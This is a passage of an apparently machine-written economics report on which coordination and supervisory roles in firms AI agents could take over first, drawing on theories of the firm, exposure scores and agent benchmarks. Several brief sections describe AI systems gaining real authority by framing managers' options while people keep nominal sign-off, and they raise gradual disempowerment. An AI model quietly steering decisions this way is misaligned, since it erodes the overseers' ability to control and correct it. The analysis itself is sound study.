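# Which coordination and supervisory roles in firms AI agents could take over first

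## Why firms have managers, and what taking over a role means

A manager in a firm directs other people's work by dividing it up, assigning it, passing on what each person needs to know, checking the results, and rewarding or disciplining the people who do it. A small firm may have only one manager. Large firms have several levels of them, so most managers report to another manager. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades. AI agents could take over some of it, because they can carry a job through many steps without a person approving each one, and economists and computer scientists have begun to ask which parts. To answer that, we need to understand what managers are for, since a firm can do without a manager only if it meets the same need in another way.

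### Why firms have managers

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that employers direct work by giving orders because using a market has costs. In theory, prices can steer workers and materials to wherever they are worth most with nobody in charge, but people have to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces most of those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. A workman who moves from one department of a factory to another therefore goes "because he is ordered to do so", and not because wages have risen there. The contract deliberately leaves the details open, since an employer who hires someone in January does not know what will need doing in July. Deciding those details later is a good part of what managers do.

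In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) used the example of a secretary to explain why a worker would agree to that. The employer cannot say in advance which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which ones they are. Leaving the choice to the employer therefore matters little to the secretary and helps the employer a lot. The argument is weaker when the worker does mind. Few people are indifferent between working on a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night, so deciding who works when is more contentious than handing out letters.

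Simon's larger claim was that large organisations split decisions among specialists because of the limits of the human mind. Nobody can know all the options or compute what would follow from each. Lines of communication and authority tie the specialists together, but splitting decisions also causes disputes. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon studied two public agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims of the programme but quarrelled continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played with adult help. Neither could work out what an extra dollar would achieve in either use, so they could not settle the dispute by calculation. Inside a firm, a dispute like this goes up to whoever has authority over both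 sides.

In a 2000 model, Luis Garicano gave a reason for firms to have several levels of managers. Most problems at work are routine. Teaching every worker to handle the rare ones would be expensive, and most workers would hardly ever use the training. It is cheaper to teach front-line workers the common cases and have them pass anything else to someone who knows more, who passes the hardest cases up again. A cashier handles an ordinary refund, the supervisor handles one without a receipt, and the store manager deals with suspected fraud. Formal models of hierarchy calculate how many levels this justifies. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes the mechanism as saving scarce attention by routing tasks within the firm.

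Imas and colleagues also modeled a small imaginary economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing. Working alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70 in the model's units, less than anyone else. In a firm with six specialists she earns 2.41, because they produce more with her there. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real wages. The example still suggests that we could undervalue a manager, or an AI system in a manager's place, if we judged them only by how well they do tasks alone.

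Managers also supervise workers, as well as fitting their work together. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain the need for supervision by incentives: most people dislike work to some degree, and in a team they may be tempted to leave it to others. Developers could in principle design AI agents that do not shirk, which would weaken the case for supervising AI workers but have little effect on the case for supervising people. However, the case for supervising AI workers might not weaken, because Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what goal an AI agent is optimising for, which is a reason to keep watching it.

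### Agents, coordination and supervision

"AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which emphasises accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasises language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. People apply the term both to systems that call one tool and to systems that pursue an objective through many steps. The second kind matters more for questions about management, so "AI agent" here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval at each step. This includes a system that collects everyone's availability, drafts a staff rota, messages people to fill the gaps and then publishes it, but not a chatbot that only drafts a rota on request.

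Coordination means dividing work, assigning it, passing on information and fitting the results together. Supervision means watching, judging, correcting, rewarding and disciplining those who do the work. A human manager often does both in one conversation, but they can be done separately. For example, a program that sends delivery drivers their next stop is coordinating them, and it starts to supervise them when it also rates their speed.

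The span of control is the number of people or AI agents who report directly to one manager. Agents are included because an AI agent may take its instructions from another AI agent. A layer is one level of managers in the chain between the top of the firm and its workers. If a firm has 64 workers and each manager has four direct reports, it needs 16 managers, then 4 above them, then 1 at the top, which makes 21 managers in three layers. With eight direct reports each, it needs nine managers in two layers.

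### Tasks, roles and who really decides

A role is a bundle of tasks together with the authority and responsibility that go with them. A shift manager's tasks include drafting next week's rota, but the manager also has the right to decide who works on Saturday and has to answer for it if the shop is short of staff. An AI agent could do most of the tasks while the manager kept that authority and responsibility. It could also take over the deciding while the manager kept some of the tasks, such as explaining the rota to staff who are unhappy with it.

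A firm can transfer authority to an AI agent in small pieces. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, separates authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it carries them out). *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) attaches authority to particular actions, and treats changing the rules about who may authorise what as another action that requires authority. Under this approach, a firm might let an agent swap two people's shifts but not change the rule on who can swap.

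The person with the right to decide may not be the one who controls the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at first neither knows what any of them would pay. Each puts effort into finding out. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she still has the right to decide.

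Write *E* for the chance that the boss is informed and *e* for the chance that the subordinate is. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Let *B* be the profit from the boss's favourite project and *α* the fraction of it that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the subordinate is scheduling software, and the manager has time to study only one rota in ten. The software always finds the rota that scores best on its programmed objective, and that rota is worth 80% as much to the manager as the one she would have chosen with full information. These figures are invented for illustration. If she signs all ten rotas, the software determines nine of them, and she gets on average 82% of the best possible value (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If she refused to sign any rota she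 had not studied, and the shop had no rota in those weeks, she would get 10%. It is therefore sensible for her to sign the rotas she has not studied, and telling her to be more diligent would not change this unless she also got more time.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and a wide span of control. A firm could easily create all three by giving a manager more direct reports on the grounds that AI has freed up her time. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and adds that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a manager who carefully chooses among three draft rotas has less control than she thinks if all three cut the same person's hours.

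One part of the theory probably applies poorly to AI. In the model, human subordinates look harder for good projects when the boss cannot overrule them, which is one of the main reasons for a boss to give away formal authority. Scheduling software searches just as hard after a manager rejects one of its drafts. If AI agents generally work this way, firms have one less reason to give formal authority to AI than to people, and one might expect managers to keep final approval for some time after AI has taken control in practice.

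### Four steps from informing to deciding

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely; the levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their levels suit someone working alongside an agent on a shared project. For a management decision, the details of the collaboration matter less than who makes the final decision. Four steps are enough to describe that: the AI informs, it recommends, it decides subject to a human veto, or it decides alone. These steps resemble the four levels in *Guideline for Trustworthy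 Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications.

Take a shop whose thirty staff expect next week's rota every Friday.

| Step | How the shop gets its rota | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI informs | The system shows expected customer numbers, leave requests and who is close to the limit on hours. The manager writes the rota. | There is no rota. |
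| 2. The AI recommends | The system drafts a complete rota. The manager signs, edits or rejects it. | There is a draft, and nobody has to work to it. |
| 3. The AI decides, subject to a veto | The system sends the rota to staff at noon on Friday unless the manager stops it. | The rota takes effect. |
| 4. The AI decides alone | The system sends out the rota and changes it when someone calls in sick. Reviewing it is nobody's job. | The rota takes effect. |

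The last column shows the difference between steps 2 and 3. At step 2 a person must approve the system's rota before it takes effect, while at step 3 it takes effect unless a person objects. At step 4 objecting is no longer anyone's job. "Alone" refers only to the individual rota, since the firm can still change the system's objective or switch it off.

Step 1 may weaken a manager's real authority, even though it can look harmless. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints parts of a 1971 essay in which Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. A management information system should therefore cut the time a manager spends receiving information, which it can do only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A dashboard that gives the manager forty more figures to read on Friday fails that test, and an overloaded manager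 is more likely to approve whatever comes next without checking it.

Step 2 covers the widest range of real situations, from a manager who rebuilds half of every draft to one who signs without reading. The steps record formal authority, so placing a decision on the scale also requires observing who has real authority over it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a usable test: human approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or take it to someone higher. The same test applies to the veto at step 3, because someone who first sees the rota at five to twelve has little chance to use a right to stop it before noon.

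Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a system's capability does not settle which step it occupies. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Error rates are one of the reasons a firm might choose a particular step. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each member of a chain of decision-makers may correct existing errors or add new ones. In the best order, the members with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors added come last. Writing in September 2025, Hadfield and Koh thought people would probably take the final place, given the state of AI at the time, but they did not think this was inevitable.

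### An order without dates

A role has passed to AI when its ordinary decisions are at step 3 or 4 and the firm no longer needs a person to make them. A person or the firm may well remain responsible for those decisions. Many roles will probably split, for example with software taking over the rota and the manager keeping the difficult conversations. The question is which coordination and supervisory roles AI agents could take over first. "Could" means that agents do the work well enough and that neither the law nor the consequences of mistakes prevent the firm from handing it over, though the firm may still choose not to.

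This report considers the order in which AI agents could take over roles, not the dates. Dates depend on how fast AI improves, what it costs to run and how keen firms are to reorganise, and a change in any of these would tend to move many roles at once. The order depends more on differences between roles, such as how soon people notice a bad decision and whether they can undo it, though an advance in one particular ability could still move some roles past others. The order also matters for gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, because some roles carry far more control over a firm than others. A role's place in the order can also depend on the workplace. Writing a rota is nearly the same task for a shop as for a hospital ward, but a gap in the shop's rota means a longer queue, while a gap in the ward's may leave patients without a nurse.

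## Breaking a manager's job into tasks

To estimate how much of a role AI agents could take over, we need a list of its tasks and the hours each one takes. For managers, no single source covers both well. The main sources are the US government's database of occupations, diaries of how managers spend their time, and records of what people use AI for at work.

### Where to get a task list

Researchers usually start with O\*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used version 30.2, which lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations. A newer version, 31.0, came out in August 2026, according to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026). O\*NET also surveys workers on how important each task is and how often they do it.

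The occupations are broad, so one list of tasks covers people who do quite different work. The leader of a contact-centre team, whose staff answer customers' calls, belongs with the first-line supervisors of office workers. Singulariki's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, an unofficial copy of the O\*NET entry, gives "Customer Service Supervisor" as another title for this occupation, but also "Office Manager" and "Accounts Payable Supervisor". The list also leaves out details about authority, such as how large a refund the supervisor may approve without asking anyone.

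How often a manager does a task is also a poor guide to how many hours it takes. A supervisor might glance at the call queue forty times a day and appraise each person twice a year, and the appraisals could still take longer in total. In a separate paper, Bouquet and Sheffi inferred time shares from the survey answers. Mouchel and colleagues use these shares, which is reasonable for comparing hundreds of occupations but rough for a single job. The task lists also go out of date. O\*NET resurveys occupations on a rolling five-year cycle (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*), so some of its entries are older than the AI agents we want to compare them with.

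Time diaries give better information about how managers spend their hours. For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), Henry Mintzberg followed five chief executives for a week each and found that half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria, in *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), had assistants log the time of 27 chief executives for 13 weeks, and meetings took up 72% of their working time. But "meeting" is too broad a category to judge whether an AI agent could do the work. In a nine-minute conversation, a manager might correct a mistake, pass on some news and notice that someone is unhappy, all of which the diary records as one entry. Both studies also cover chief executives, whose weeks have little in common with a team leader's. To learn how its own supervisors spend their time, a firm would probably have to ask them to keep diaries in both a busy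 week and a quiet one.

In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched sessions with its Claude models to O\*NET's occupational groups and surveyed some of the users. Managers made up 23% of survey respondents, against 7% of US employment, yet management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that managers use Claude for things other than managing. For instance, a manager's request for help with a spreadsheet would be counted under another occupation. Many respondents, especially the more experienced, named judgment and management as things AI lacks.

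This is weak evidence about what AI could do, because it covers only one company's customers and the survey results exclude people who rarely use Claude. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the January 2026 edition of the index reported usage for only 17.2% of O\*NET tasks. If a contact centre's scheduling software contains another company's AI, the index does not record that use. A task with no recorded use may be one that AI cannot do, one that people do with a different product, or one that firms have not yet tried using AI for.

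One would start from the O\*NET list, remove the tasks the supervisor does not do, take the hours for each remaining task from a diary, and check the result against the usage data. Some entries then need splitting. "Dealing with absences" might include noticing that someone has not logged in, finding a replacement, and deciding whether to believe the excuse. An agent could be good at the first two and still be the wrong choice for the third.

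### How exposure scores work

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Most current measures derive from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023. They asked human raters and GPT-4 whether access to a language model would cut the time for each task by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if the model would also need additional software or the ability to handle images, and 0 otherwise.

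An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores. If task *i* takes up a share *h*ᵢ of working time and has score *β*ᵢ, then

exposure = *h*₁*β*₁ + *h*₂*β*₂ + *h*₃*β*₃ + …

The 0.5 is a judgment about how much credit to give today for a saving that depends on software nobody has built or connected yet. Mouchel and colleagues recomputed the results with other values. Using the 2023 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations that score above one half is 5.5 million if such tasks get no credit and 74.1 million if they get full credit.

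They also re-rated every task using seven openly available models and a 2026 description of AI that can browse the web, manage email and calendars, and work in ordinary office software. Each model had to split the task into parts and base its rating on the part that takes most of the time. Without the adjustment to match Claude usage, the range narrows to between 13.9 and 48.7 million workers. This is mainly because the 2023 ratings put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need extra software or image handling, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there.

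The extra software matters a lot for supervisors because much of what they work with is in the firm's own systems. Drafting a rota in a spreadsheet would count in full under the 2026 rules. Checking recorded calls might count for half or for nothing, depending on whether the rater assumes the AI can access the recordings.

The instructions given to raters can also determine a score in advance. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) gives its model a sensitive conversation about a staff member's welfare as an example of a task with low exposure. Mouchel and colleagues instruct raters to assign a zero when live interaction between people is most of the work. These ratings may well be right, but a low score for coaching or discipline under such rules mostly reflects an assumption, so it is not independent evidence that AI cannot coach.

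To make the reasoning easier to inspect, Wan and colleagues had language models simulate a worker doing each task with a chatbot, and recorded the steps, the normal time for each and the time saved. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Claude usage was low for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. Because the workers were simulated, the time savings are still a model's estimates, and they don't show how well agents coordinate work in practice.

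### What the scores show for managers and supervisors

Management rates as highly exposed to AI in theory. *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, a March 2026 Anthropic study, compares the 2023 ratings with Claude usage. Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, reports the values behind the study's chart, which shows 91.3% theoretical coverage for management occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones. These percentages appear to count tasks that need extra software in full. The chart shows 89% for legal work, while Mouchel and colleagues get an average of 0.49 from the same ratings when they count such tasks as half.

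Observed coverage is much lower, at 34.3% for office and administrative work, the group that includes office supervisors. This measure gives automated use full weight and assistance half weight. Customer service representatives, whom contact-centre leaders supervise, were at 70.1%, the second highest of any occupation. A leader's workload could therefore shrink because the team gets smaller, even if AI never became good at supervising.

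The newest figures come from *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), which examines whether a worker could hand a task to an agent, rather than whether AI would speed it up. Two Claude models rated every O\*NET task on four levels. At the third, partial delegation, an agent does substantial parts by itself, but a person must still do an essential step or review the result before anyone uses it. At the fourth, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. For managers, 81.8% of task weight reached at least partial delegation, the highest share of any major occupational group, but very little reached full delegation. Clerical workers had a slightly lower total, 78.3%, but by far the largest share of fully delegable work.

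The models also recorded the obstacles to handing each task to an agent, and a task could have several. Access to systems, data or places was an obstacle for 74.0% of managers' task weight, in-person trust or persuasion for 51.6%, and legal or professional accountability for 35.5%. A firm can often solve the access problem by connecting an agent to its systems. Better software is less likely to remove the other two obstacles, so tasks where access is the only obstacle seem like better candidates for an early handover.

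First-line supervisors are mostly outside the 81.8%. The international classification behind that figure puts office supervisors among technicians and associate professionals, who average 64.4%, and shop supervisors among service and sales workers, who average 39.6%. Those groups include many other jobs, so neither average is an estimate for supervisors. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) scores supervisors separately, with 0.483 for supervisors of office workers and 0.500 for supervisors in both retail and food service. Marketing managers also score 0.500, which suggests that averages like these are not much use for ranking roles. The same score can also describe very different jobs. On the 2023 scale, 0.483 over 29 equally weighted tasks could mean 28 tasks at one half and one at zero, or 14 tasks at one, which AI speeds up unaided, and 15 at zero, which it does not speed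 up enough to count.

The delegation figures are also uncertain. The share of the world's work that is at least partly delegable is 35.3% by one model's ratings and 51.4% by the other's. One model's ratings also rose sharply when its instructions described it as a coding agent. In a check on 300 tasks, human raters rated 50 as fully delegable, but the models' combined rating was one level lower for 42 of those. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño trace the disagreement almost entirely to whether a person still needs to check the result. This matters for supervisory roles because checking results is a large part of what supervisors do.

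### A team leader's week

The example below illustrates the arithmetic. Its hours are invented, and so is the assumption that AI can do 80% of the first three tasks and none of the rest.

| Task | Hours a week | Hours AI saves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring calls | 10 | 8.0 |
| Scheduling | 6 | 4.8 |
| Reporting | 6 | 4.8 |
| Coaching | 8 | 0 |
| Exceptions (cases outside the normal rules) | 6 | 0 |
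| Hiring and discipline | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 17.6 |

AI saves 17.6 of the 40 hours, or 44%, and the leader still has 22.4 hours of work.

An exposure score for the same week could be different. Suppose scheduling and reporting score 1, monitoring needs extra software, and the other tasks score 0. The job's exposure is then 30% with no credit for monitoring, 42.5% with half credit and 55% with full credit. A task counts as exposed once AI halves the time it takes, so 55% exposure would not mean that AI saves 55% of the hours. Halving the time spent on scheduling, reporting and monitoring would save 11 hours, or 27.5% of the week. The 80% in the table therefore has to come from tests of agents on the actual tasks, after subtracting the time people spend checking the output.

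Saving 44% of team leaders' hours does not remove 44% of their posts. A contact centre with one team still needs its leader, who now has 17.6 hours free a week. With ten teams, the savings total 176 hours, the equivalent of 4.4 full-time leaders, but they are spread over ten people who still have to coach staff and settle complaints. The firm can cut posts only by merging teams or moving tasks between leaders, and a leader who takes on more staff also takes on more coaching. The firm may prefer to spend the time on better coaching. In the model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026), when AI automates one task, the remaining tasks become more important.

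### Why the tasks are in one job

The calculation treats the six tasks as separable, but they may not be. A leader who listens to calls learns that one person rushes elderly customers and another does not understand the refund policy, and she coaches them on these problems. If AI does the listening, she may save eight hours but no longer know what to say in the eight hours she spends coaching. Suppose she keeps five hours of listening for that reason. AI then does 80% of the remaining 17 hours of monitoring, scheduling and reporting, and the saving falls from 17.6 hours to 13.6, or 34% of her week.

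*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) builds this objection into a model of a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of the tasks or do that task alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, where the tasks are easy to separate, AI takes one over and the human job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person keeps both tasks. Notes on a talk at Princeton list three things that can hold a bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and outcomes that can only be measured jointly. The notes give the example of radiologists, who also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

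Listening to calls and coaching are linked because what a team leader learns from one helps her do the other. Both may also affect the same outcome, such as customer ratings. If ratings fall after the firm gives listening to AI and leaves coaching with the leader, it is hard to tell whether the AI flagged the wrong calls or the leader coached badly. Scheduling and reporting seem easier to separate from the rest of the job, although a leader who writes the rota learns who keeps asking to swap shifts.

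But firms chose which tasks to bundle into a job, and they can change the bundle. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between two costs. In a broad job, the firm pays for the worker's most expensive skill even while she does something simple. In narrow jobs, it pays for the time people spend handing work to each other. AI can make it cheaper to combine tasks in one job by shortening the tasks, or cheaper to split them up by shortening the hand-offs.

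In the contact centre, this might mean taking all coaching away from team leaders. Ten teams need 80 hours of coaching a week, which is enough work for two full-time coaches. These coaches would work from AI summaries of calls they had not heard, so the disagreement is about how much of what a leader learns by listening is also in a summary. A firm could test this by having some coaches use summaries and others listen to the calls, then comparing their staff's later calls.

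Some evidence suggests that firms do change which tasks make up a job. Wang and colleagues measured the AI exposure of about 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They attribute 52% of the fall in average exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward to firms advertising different kinds of jobs, and 39.5% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs. The 39.5% covers all kinds of work, not just supervision, and job adverts don't always match what new employees end up doing. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), direct evidence about how AI changes the bundles of tasks within real projects is still limited.

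Even a strong bundle may protect only some of the people involved. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), bundling can preserve the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. Many contact centres employ quality analysts, who score samples of calls and send the results to team leaders. If AI scored every call, a team leader might keep her job because it combines the scores with coaching and handling hard cases, but the analyst might have little left to do.

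## Testing whether AI agents can coordinate work

The team leader's saving of 17.6 hours depended on an invented figure, that AI could do 80% of some of her tasks. Measuring the real figure is harder for coordination than for most work, because a project's result depends on the workers as well as the manager. Testers can check a program written by an agent by running it, but when a project managed by an agent fails, the agent may have divided the work badly or given sensible tasks to workers who could not do them.

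One solution is to keep the workers the same and change only the plan. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents delegate to other agents, includes a reference plan for each task. One task is to produce a spreadsheet and slides about some research papers. In its reference plan, two agents first look around without changing anything, then five others read one paper each, and two more produce the spreadsheet and slides. If a team fails with its own plan but succeeds with the reference plan, the planning was at fault, whereas if it fails with both, the problem was probably the workers.

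It also helps to compare the team with a single agent that does the whole job. A coordinator adds time and expense, which are wasted if the team does no better than one agent working alone.

### GPT-5 as a project manager

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an AI manager would need to be able to do: break a vague goal into tasks, give each task to a suitable person or AI agent, follow progress, change the plan when something unexpected happens, and keep the person who set the goal informed. Nearly all of this is coordination. The list doesn't include rewarding and disciplining workers, which are part of supervision.

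The manager works on a graph of tasks, where an arrow from one task to another means that the second depends on the first. For example, someone has to gather the figures for a quarterly report before anyone can check them. During the project, the manager can add or remove tasks, split them into smaller ones, or change their dependencies. It can also assign a task to a worker, send a message, or inspect a task to see what the worker has produced.

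Masters and colleagues model the project as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several parties with possibly different goals act in a shared situation, each sees only part of it, and chance affects what happens. The manager can see the task graph and the messages, but it may not see what is in a worker's files unless it looks, and it may not know how much the client cares about speed compared with cost or quality. The client can also change those priorities during the project. An AI manager, like a human one, therefore has to decide how much effort to spend on finding out what is going on.

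To test this, they built MA-Gym, a simulator with 20 workflows, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a university accreditation. The workers were AI agents and simulated people. GPT-5 managed each workflow five times in each of three ways, with at most 100 actions per run. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

| How the GPT-5 manager worked | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
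|---|---|---|
| Took actions of randomly chosen types | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned about what to do at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigned every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned all the tasks at the start and left the workers alone achieved the most. It was also much faster than the step-by-step manager in 16 of the 20 workflows, but it broke more rules. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 hours on average, largely because tasks were waiting for simulated people to finish other work. It completed 80% of the tasks it created but achieved only 31% of its goals, so much of the finished work seems not to have been what the client wanted.

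The best approach also depended on the project. Assigning everything at once had its largest advantage in launches and campaigns, where there was a lot to do. In contract negotiation, accreditation and similar paperwork, the step-by-step manager kept a clear lead on compliance, at 0.579 against 0.419. No approach combined high goal completion, compliance and speed.

These low scores are hard to interpret because Masters and colleagues compared AI managers only with one another. A human manager with the same workers might also have fallen well short of 1. Management behaviour can also change quickly between models, so these October 2025 results may not apply to a model from late 2026. GPT-5 split tasks 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and created 26 times as many dependency links, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for status updates.

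### When adding agents makes the work worse

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source systems in which several agents work together, mostly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. Cemri and colleagues worked with six expert annotators to sort the failures into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification and losing track of the conversation. Redesigning the systems improved the results. The failure rates overstate how many failures poor coordination caused, because they include tasks that a single agent would also have failed.

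Some of these failures resemble ones that occur in offices. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to settle on a probability. In one case, an agent gave up a correct view when the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and hold private information, much as departments do. One type of failure it describes is an undiscovered capability, where another agent could have helped but nobody discovered that it could.

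Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude 3.7 to 4.5 generations, on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that talked to one another, and agents that both reported to a coordinator and talked to one another. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

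Averaged over all six kinds of task, teams of agents did about as well as single agents, but the results varied by task. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams succeeded 17.0% to 34.6% of the time, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

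The logs show that the results differed so much because only the financial task had useful work for several agents. Crafting a wall in the game takes three steps: find the recipe, put the materials on the grid, and craft. The coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, but only the third was necessary. In the financial task, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, because none of them needed the others' answers first.

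Kim and colleagues fixed the type of team in advance, so a coordinator could not decide to use one agent. The losses show how much dividing work that should stay together hurts performance, but not that an AI manager with a free choice would divide it. The fixed budget also left each team member with less computing power, whereas a firm could pay for more.

Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will reduce the need for coordination between AI agents in many jobs, because one agent will do the whole job. Firms would still need to coordinate people.

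Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Imas and colleagues quote a more alarming figure from the same study, that uncoordinated agents amplify errors by up to 17.2 times, but this is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by failures between agents.

Newer models can delegate well in at least one setting. In the *Delegent* system (November 2026), a strong model hands parts of a programming job to a smaller, cheaper one. GPT-6.1-Sol handed over much of its editing and testing, which cut its costs to 34% of what it spent working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 planned first and used the smaller model mainly to learn about the code, writing longer briefs (about 130 words, compared with 45). Its costs fell only to 69%, but it solved slightly more tasks than it did alone.

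Organising a large group is much harder than delegating to one helper. In October 2026, Imas and colleagues described current models as "still fairly poor at coordinating". Much of their evidence comes from the 2025 studies by Cemri and Kim, which are weak evidence about models in late 2026. But they also report a more recent observation from OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems. The researchers observed that many agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work. This suggests that the problem persists at large scale, even though small teams have improved.

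### Choosing a direction and knowing when to stop

Managers often have to choose between two plans before anyone can know which is better. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can make such choices, using old records of agents at work on software and machine-learning research. The 502 questions in its test, Taste-Bench, come from points where two attempts at the same job went in different directions and one turned out better, or where an agent took a wrong turn and later corrected it. For each question, the model sees the record up to that point and has to choose.

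Each model was given every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing would therefore score 25%. The best of the 14 models in September 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59.7%. On average, the models scored 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, and 21.0% when the answer depended on substantial later work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

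The 62.3% seems worse for an AI manager than the more striking 21.0%, because the record already contained a fact that ruled out one of the options and the models still failed more than a third of the time. The 21.0% may partly reflect questions that nobody could have answered at that point. Missing a crucial email is a more ordinary problem than being unable to predict the future, and probably an easier one to fix.

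We also do not know whether people would do better. Farach (2026) points out in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* that the only human judgments Pan and colleagues published were made after the reviewers had seen the outcomes. Models may also improve. Training one model on the reasoning of a second model that had the right answers raised the first model's accuracy on new software questions by 17.9 percentage points. A firm does not need to predict which option is better when it can cheaply try both. A contact centre can test two call scripts for a week and keep the better one, but it cannot test a dismissal this way.

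Agents also find it hard to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests agents on analyses that follow the stages of DMAIC (define, measure, analyse, improve, control), a standard method for improving business processes. In some cases, the data show that the agent should not go on to the next stage. The benchmark pairs each of these with a case at the same point where the data support continuing.

When stopping was the right decision, the models stopped only 10% to 25% of the time, and models with much better overall scores did no better. No agent got both versions right in more than 7 of the 40 pairs. In a couple of pairs, agents often went back and did another analysis even after a check had succeeded. In both situations they did more work than the evidence justified. This is a serious weakness in a coordinator, because one of a manager's more valuable decisions is to cancel a project before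 it takes more of other people's time.

### Approving other people's projects

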